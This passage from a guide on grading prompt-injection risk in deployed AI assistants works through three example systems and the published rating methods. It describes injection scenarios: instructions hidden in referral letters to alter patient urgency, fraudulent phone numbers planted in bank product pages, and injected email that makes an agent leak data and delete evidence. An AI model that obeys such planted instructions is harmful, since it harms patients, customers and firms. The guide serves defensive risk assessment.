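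In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can give the same grade to very different risks, and that it is especially likely to mislead when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. That pattern is common in prompt injection. Strangers constantly test public chatbots that can do little harm, while an internal assistant with access to the whole firm may face a serious attack once in several years.

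Multiplication causes a bigger problem in OWASP's repository design, which multiplies nine metrics, each between 0 and 1. If every metric is 0.5, which OWASP defines as a medium vulnerability, the product is about 0.002. If one metric is 0, the product is zero even when the other eight are 1. A system could therefore make critical decisions with almost no protection and still get a zero for this part of its score because it was faultless in one other respect.

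AIVSS 0.8 adds its factors instead of multiplying them, so a single zero can't erase the rest. But adding them gives each factor equal weight. OWASP gives a total (F) of 6.5 both to an assistant that uses no outside tools and to an agent with broad access to the machine it runs on. The assistant reaches that total because it gets full points for language, context, persistence and self-modification. AIVSS therefore raises both scores by the same share of the points left below the maximum, even though the two agents have very different reach.

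OWASP warns raters not to average AIVSS scores and says to treat scores within the same severity band as equivalent, but it regards the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because the boundary for high lies between them. In its example of the assistant with no tools, an attacker gradually changes the assistant's goals over a long series of conversations. The base score is 2.1, and the final score is 7.1 (high). The final score includes a full point for self-modification, though OWASP's definition gives half a point to an agent that can change only its own prompts and settings. With half a point, the score is 6.7 (medium), so the boundary can be no more reliable than the rater's judgement about self-modification.

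CVSS also turns categories into numbers and multiplies them, so its decimal scores call for the same caution. Its weights were fitted to experts' severity bands, which makes its results more credible than those of an untested formula, but this doesn't mean that a vulnerability scored 8 is twice as severe as one scored 4.

A firm should calculate with real quantities when it has them, such as a tested success rate or the most an agent can spend. If it has only grades, it can take the worst row or, as CERT/CC does, write down the result it wants for every combination. Either way, it has to record the boundary, the domain and the reach separately, because the published methods treat them so differently.

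| Method | Deployment boundary | Domain | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 with the environmental score | An ordinary login usually subtracts about one point | A high integrity requirement adds up to 1.8 points to the answer-corrupting attack | Counts through the damage to data and systems |
| Microsoft's classification | No term for a login | No term in the prompt injection rows | Counts other users' data and privileged actions, whatever the amount |
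| AIVSS 0.8 (OWASP) | Lowers the base score, but little of the reduction survives in a highly capable agent | Appears only in the definition of autonomy | Counts in the base score and again in factors such as tools and autonomy |
| Repository design (OWASP) | Has the same privilege weights as CVSS 3.1 | Has its own metric, Decision Criticality, and four environmental requirements | Includes data sensitivity, but has no metric for tools |
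| CERT/CC's draft | No term | Counts physical harm and public safety | Counts the agent's independence and what it can affect |
| Attack paths (Nagaraja and Bahsi) | Counts the privileges needed at each step | Determines the attacker's goals, but doesn't raise the score | Counts through the goals the attacker can achieve |

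## Three systems rated from start to finish

The scheme in this section is only an illustration, simple enough to work through by hand. For each channel, the rater chooses one number for opportunity and one for consequence.

| Number | Opportunity: who can write to the channel | Consequence: the worst credible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few named editors | Trivial |
| 2 | Any employee | A recoverable error |
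| 3 | Identified outsiders, such as suppliers | Loss of money or confidential data |
| 4 | Anyone | Injury or irreversible loss |

The rater then multiplies the two numbers. A product of 1–3 is low, 4–6 is medium, 8–9 is high and 12–16 is critical. The rater gives the system the grade of its highest-scoring row.

| Opportunity | Trivial (1) | Recoverable (2) | Money or data (3) | Injury or irreversible (4) |
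|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few editors (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, low | 4, medium |
| Any employee (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Identified outsiders (3) | 3, low | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, critical |
| Anyone (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, critical | 16, critical |

Since the numbers are ranks, not quantities, it is safer to treat the grid as a lookup table and change any cell that looks wrong. The top right cell may be one of these, because it gives a system that three pharmacists could use to cause a death the same grade as a chatbot that the public can make write limericks. A hospital might well raise that cell to high.

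A leak of confidential data can't be undone either, but the scheme rates leaks at 3. It reserves 4 for losses as serious as an injury, such as the loss of someone's life savings.

The opportunity number leaves out how well the model resists injection, because published success rates rarely come from tests that resemble the system being rated. A firm that has tested its own defences can adjust the rating afterwards to account for them.

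For channels open to anyone, this scheme's grades are mostly one step more severe than those used so far. The manufacturer's email row, provisionally rated high, would score 4 × 3 = 12, which is critical. There is no single correct grade, but a firm shouldn't mix grades from two schemes in the same list.

### A travel-policy assistant

Employees ask this assistant questions such as which class of train ticket they may buy. It reads only the firm's travel-policy pages, which three people in the travel office edit. It has no tools and no memory shared between users.

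The direct row gets a 2 for opportunity because any employee can sign in and type. It gets a 1 for consequence because a successful injection changes only the answer the attacker sees, and the finance department checks expense claims against the written policy. Multiplying the two scores gives 2, which is low.

The indirect row gets a 1 for opportunity because only the three editors can write to the pages, and the pages copy nothing from other sites. The consequence is also 1, because an altered page might tell an employee to claim €40 for dinner instead of €30, and finance would correct the claim. Some raters would call that a recoverable error and choose 2, but the product would still be low.

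The assistant's overall grade is **low**.

### A hospital assistant that reads referral letters

Family doctors' practices send this hospital letters about patients who need a specialist. Each morning, the assistant reads the new letters and prepares a list with a one-line summary and a suggested urgency for each patient. Booking clerks run the assistant and can add instructions, such as leaving out patients who have moved away. Specialists use the list to decide whom to see first. The assistant can't send anything or book appointments.

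The clerks are the direct attackers. There are dozens of them, some temporary, so "a few named editors" would be too generous and the opportunity is 2. Clerks can't edit the list by hand, but one could use injection to make the assistant mark a relative's case as urgent or a stranger's urgent case as routine. A patient with cancer might then wait months for treatment, so the consequence is 4. The product is 8, which is high.

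For the letters, the opportunity is 3. The senders are outsiders, but the hospital knows every practice and accepts letters only through a system that verifies the sender. The consequence is 4 again, partly because the model reads all the day's letters in one sequence. An instruction hidden in one letter can therefore change what specialists read in the list about another practice's patient. The product is 12, which is critical.

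The assistant's overall grade is **critical**, although all its users are staff and all its letters come from practices the hospital knows.

### A public bank chatbot

A bank's website has a chatbot that explains the bank's accounts and loans to any visitor. It reads the bank's product pages, but it can't see a customer's account or carry out a transaction.

The direct row scores 4 for opportunity, the highest possible, and 1 for consequence, the lowest. A visitor might persuade the chatbot to recommend a rival's mortgage, but would gain only a screenshot of the reply. Multiplying the two scores gives 4, which is medium.

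The product pages get a 2 for opportunity because staff in many departments can edit them. Suppose an employee adds a hidden line that makes the chatbot give out a fraudster's telephone number as the bank's own. A visible false number would soon attract complaints, but hidden text would show up only in the chatbot's answers. Customers who called the number could lose money, but the bank can often stop or refund a payment, so the consequence is 3 rather than 4. Multiplying 2 by 3 gives a severity of 6, which is also medium.

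The chatbot's overall grade is **medium**. Its worst row is the one that the public can't write to.

### Comparing the scheme with a published rating

The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to help organisations apply its voluntary code. The guide suggests rating indirect injection as high for a chatbot that a firm uses for recruitment, and low for one that summarises internal documents.

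The scheme reproduces the high rating. Anyone can send in a CV, and hiring the wrong person is a serious but usually recoverable error, so the product is 4 × 2 = 8. The low rating depends on who can write the "internal" documents. If a few editors write them, the product is at most 3 unless someone could suffer an injury or irreversible loss. If employees also save suppliers' brochures among them, outsiders can write to the channel, and even a recoverable error gives 3 × 2 = 6, or medium. Elsewhere in the guide, Sotiropoulos warns that a chatbot that summarises documents may be vulnerable to indirect injection, and recommends checking PDFs. A firm should therefore find out who wrote its documents before it copies the low rating.

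### Adding email to the travel assistant

Now suppose the firm lets the travel assistant read employees' email to find booking confirmations, and send email to forward itineraries. The same employees use it, and they still ask only about travel.

Anyone can send an employee an email, so the opportunity for this channel is 4. Mailboxes contain contracts, passport scans and salary letters, so the consequence is 3. The assistant's worst indirect row rises from 1 × 1 = 1 to 4 × 3 = 12, and its overall grade rises from low to **critical**.

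The attack would work much like the one on the manufacturer's assistant. In a version OWASP describes, the agent also deletes the stranger's email to hide the attack. The travel assistant can't delete mail, so some evidence would remain, but the data would still be gone.

The new tool also affects the old channels. Unlike a new source of text, which adds a row to the table, a new tool can raise the consequence in every row. For example, one of the three editors could now make the assistant forward private mail by planting an instruction in a policy page. The consequence in the policy-page row rises to 3, but the product is still low, at 1 × 3 = 3.

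Sotiropoulos recommends a check that would have caught this. The firm lists every proposed connection and its permissions, then asks a security specialist what harm the system could do with them, including by using the connections in the wrong order.

The firm has two obvious ways to lower the grade:

- **Read less.** If the assistant read only messages that the mail system had verified as coming from the firm's booking companies, the opportunity would fall to 3 and the product to 9, or high.
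- **Send less.** If the assistant could write only to the traveller, and the software blocked images and outside links in its answers, the worst credible result would be a false itinerary. The consequence would fall to 2 and the product to 8, also high.

With both restrictions, the product is 3 × 2 = 6, or medium. With only one, the grade is still high because each restriction alone leaves a serious weakness. Attackers can break into booking companies' accounts, and a stranger who can't steal anything can still make employees miss flights.

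### Changing one disputed number

Reasonable people will disagree about some of these numbers. The table changes one in each of the original systems.

| System | Disputed number | Original grade | Revised grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Consequence in the chat box: 1 or 2? | 2 × 1 = 2, low | 2 × 2 = 4, medium |
| Hospital assistant | Opportunity for the letters: 3 or 2? | 3 × 4 = 12, critical | 2 × 4 = 8, high |
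| Bank chatbot | Consequence in the chat box: 1 or 2? | 2 × 3 = 6, medium (product pages) | 4 × 2 = 8, high (chat box) |

People dispute whether anyone treats the travel assistant's answers as permission. An employee might get it to approve a business-class flight, then attach a screenshot to the expense claim. If finance accepts screenshots, the firm pays and has to recover the money later, so the consequence rating is 2. The firm can easily settle the question by announcing that the assistant's answers don't count as approval.

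For the hospital, the original 3 is more convincing than a 2. A 2 would be justified if a practice were as trustworthy as an employee, and the hospital does know the practice and can stop accepting its letters. But the hospital doesn't choose whom the practice employs, and a letter may include words that the practice copied from a patient's online form. If anyone could fill in that form, a 4 would be better still, although the grade would be critical either way.

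The bank chatbot's rating depends on what happens after a visitor persuades it to promise a cheap loan. If the bank can ignore the promise, the consequence is trivial. If staff have to investigate each complaint and sometimes honour the offer, the consequence is a recoverable error, and the grade is high because anyone can try it. The bank's lawyers are better placed than its security team to judge which outcome applies.

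Raising or lowering each number by one step, where the scale allows, gives 17 variations across the three systems. Six change the overall grade, always by one level: one for the travel assistant, two for the hospital and three for the bank. A rater who tries these variations before the meeting can use it to discuss the numbers that affect the grade.

The people who want to release the system shouldn't have the final say on those numbers. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, recommends that people outside development and operations challenge the risk classification of high-risk systems. AIUC certifies AI agents and declares a commercial interest in outside assessment, but this advice is still sound. A firm can follow it without hiring anyone by giving the job to a different department.

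### What each grade should trigger

OWASP proposes two groups to control the release of AI agents. A governance board of senior staff decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows, where they may run and what minimum controls they need. A committee that includes security, privacy and engineering specialists rates each system as high, moderate or low risk, before release and again after major changes. The rating determines how much review and testing the system gets, whether it needs further simulated attacks or human approval, and whether the decision goes to the board. Low-risk systems can go through a shorter process.

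OWASP doesn't set the scores that separate the three classes. It expects the committee to combine AIVSS scores with judgement. A firm that sent every high or critical score to the board would send a lot, since all ten of OWASP's worked examples score at least 7.1. Each firm has to write its own thresholds, ideally before it has a particular product to approve.

Sotiropoulos is more specific about evidence, and says larger organisations should require a completed threat model before they approve a major release. A threat model is a written account of how attackers could reach the system and what harm they could do, so the channel table is a good start on one. The threat model determines what testers try. For example, if it lists uploaded PDFs as a route for indirect injection, the tests have to include PDFs. The guide also recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

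The next table lists rules for the four grades, based on these ideas. The division between grades is illustrative, and neither source prescribes it. Each grade includes the controls and tests of the grades below it.

| Grade | Release | Required controls | Testing | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | After a short review | Minimum permissions; logs | Ordinary security test before release | Product owner |
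| Medium | After fixing serious findings | A named owner for each channel; limits on who can edit sources | Injection tests on the worst channels, repeated yearly | Product owner and security team |
| High | To a small group first, with written conditions | Limits on actions and recipients, enforced by ordinary software | Independent testers who adapt their attacks, repeated quarterly | Committee separate from the developers |
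| Critical | Not until a redesign lowers the grade | Removal of a channel, a permission or a use | Full test of the new design | Governance board, for any temporary exception |

The testing intervals come from two sources. Sotiropoulos suggests adding prompt injection to a chatbot's annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. AIUC's standard requires outside testing against hostile inputs at least every quarter. AIUC carries out such evaluations itself, so it benefits from a shorter interval. A year is probably enough for a medium-rated system that hasn't changed.

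Temporary exceptions need an expiry date, or they become permanent. The approval should also list the users, data, tools, actions and limits within which the organisation has approved the system, which AIUC calls the operating envelope. If the travel assistant is approved for "answering questions from the policy pages", nobody can later claim that the approval also covered email.

A certificate from the model's supplier shouldn't replace any of these tests. AIUC argues that such certificates don't show whether a customer has configured a particular system properly. AIUC has an interest in this argument, since its own certificate covers deployed agents. But the travel assistant supports it, because the same model, with the same certificate, could be used in both the version rated low and the version rated critical.

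Under these rules, the travel assistant can go ahead without email after a short review. The bank has to test whether hidden text on a product page changes the chatbot's answers. It should also limit editing of those pages to a few named people, which would lower that row's score to 1 × 3 = 3, or low. The chatbot would still be rated medium because of its chat box, but the bank would have removed the more harmful attack for very little money.

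The hospital can't release its assistant as designed. Three changes would help:

1. The assistant reads each letter in a separate session, so that an instruction in one can't affect another patient's summary.
2. Ordinary program code copies the practice's own urgency mark onto the list, where neither a letter nor a clerk's instruction can alter it.
3. A specialist reads the original letter before deciding that any patient can wait.

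If specialists actually read the letters, an injected summary becomes a recoverable error. The letter row falls to 3 × 2 = 6 and the clerks' row to 2 × 2 = 4, so the assistant's rating drops to medium. The hospital should check this by planting false summaries and counting how many the specialists catch. It should also compare the time they save with the time they spend reading the letters, because even a medium risk isn't worth taking if the assistant saves no time.

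Sotiropoulos also suggests turning off features that the system doesn't need, which is easy to do. If all the letters arrive as text, the hospital can block image input so that nobody can hide an instruction in an image.

### When to rate the system again

A rating is valid only for the system that the rater examined. Five kinds of change call for a new one.

| Change | What to rate again | Example |
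|---|---|---|
| New data source | Add a row | The bank chatbot starts quoting customers' reviews. Anyone can plant a fraudster's number there, so the row is 4 × 3 = 12, critical. |
| New tool or permission | The consequence in every row | The travel assistant gets email. |
| New user group | The opportunity in the chat row | The firm opens the travel assistant to partner companies. The row is 3 × 1 = 3, still low. |
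| New use | The consequence wherever people rely on the new answers | The travel office adds vaccination advice to its pages. That row goes from 1 × 1 to 1 × 4 = 4, medium. |
| New model | Any credit for earlier tests | The bank's supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot. |

Replacing the model doesn't change who can write to a channel or what harm could follow, so both numbers stay the same. But earlier test results no longer count, because even models in the same family can differ a lot in how well they resist injection, as the GPT-5.6 models did. A customer may not know that the supplier has switched models unless the contract requires notice. AIUC recommends keeping evidence of suppliers' duty to give this notice.

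Smaller changes can matter too. Sotiropoulos recommends new threat modelling whenever an organisation adds or alters a setting, and gives the example of a feedback form, which adds another place to type an injection. AIUC prefers a targeted review to a full re-rating if the organisation can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. When the rating has one row per channel, this is usually easy to show for a new data source, but a new tool requires checking every row.

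Two changes can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose the travel assistant gains access to email, with no way to send anything out. A month later, another team lets it open web pages so that it can check train times. Each team reviews its own change and finds no way to steal data. With both changes in place, a stranger's email can make the assistant open a web address that contains private details. OWASP tells assessors to consider such combinations, which is easier when one person owns the table.

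The firm can react only to changes it knows about. Sotiropoulos recommends a log of every change to the system prompt and the model's settings, with the date, the person responsible and a description. It should also alert administrators when someone edits an instruction that serves as a safeguard.

Some reasons for a new rating come from outside the system. OWASP names new attack techniques, new regulatory guidance and quarterly or annual risk reviews. AIUC adds incidents and near misses. If a specialist at the hospital notices that the list describes a suspected cancer as routine and corrects it in time, nobody is harmed, but the hospital has learned that its worst case is realistic.

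### Common rating errors

Giving the whole system a single grade is the easiest error to spot, because nobody can say which channel the grade refers to. The grade is often an average. With email included, the travel assistant scores 2 for the chat box, 3 for the policy pages and 12 for incoming mail. The average is about 5.7, which looks medium, and a firm that relied on it would skip the redesign that the email score requires. The error also shows when the firm closes a dangerous channel and nobody knows whether the grade should change.

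Raters who take "internal" to mean "trusted" tend to see that only employees can log in and give every row an opportunity number of 2, including incoming email. The email row then scores 2 × 3 = 6 instead of 12, so it drops from critical to medium. A reviewer can catch this by asking who wrote the last ten items the assistant read. If any of them came from outside the firm, an opportunity number of 2 is too low.

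A rater who copies the domain from a department's name can grade a system too high or too low. At a hospital, a rater might give the travel-policy assistant a consequence of 4 because the whole organisation is "clinical". The chat row would then be 2 × 4 = 8, and a tool that tells staff about train tickets would need independent testers. The same hospital might file its canteen chatbot under "catering" and give its menu pages 1 × 1 = 1. A false answer about nuts could kill someone, so the row should be 1 × 4 = 4, or medium. Identical consequence numbers for every system in a department, with no bad answer written beside them, are a sign of this error.

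You can tell that a rater has given credit for an untested filter when the opportunity score falls in the week the firm buys it and the file contains the supplier's brochure but no test report. For the travel assistant's email, a rater might lower the opportunity score from 4 to 2 because the filter "blocks nearly everything", which would bring the row's rating down to medium. But strangers can still write to the mailbox, so the score is still 4. Any credit for the filter belongs in a separate note, with the test that supports it and the harm that the test covered.

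AIVSS gives a mitigation no credit by default, but OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes defences that nobody has validated under realistic attack. The default is the better rule, because an assessor who relied on that definition could cut the score of OWASP's internet-facing agent from 9.9 to 8.2, from critical to high, by installing a filter without ever testing it.
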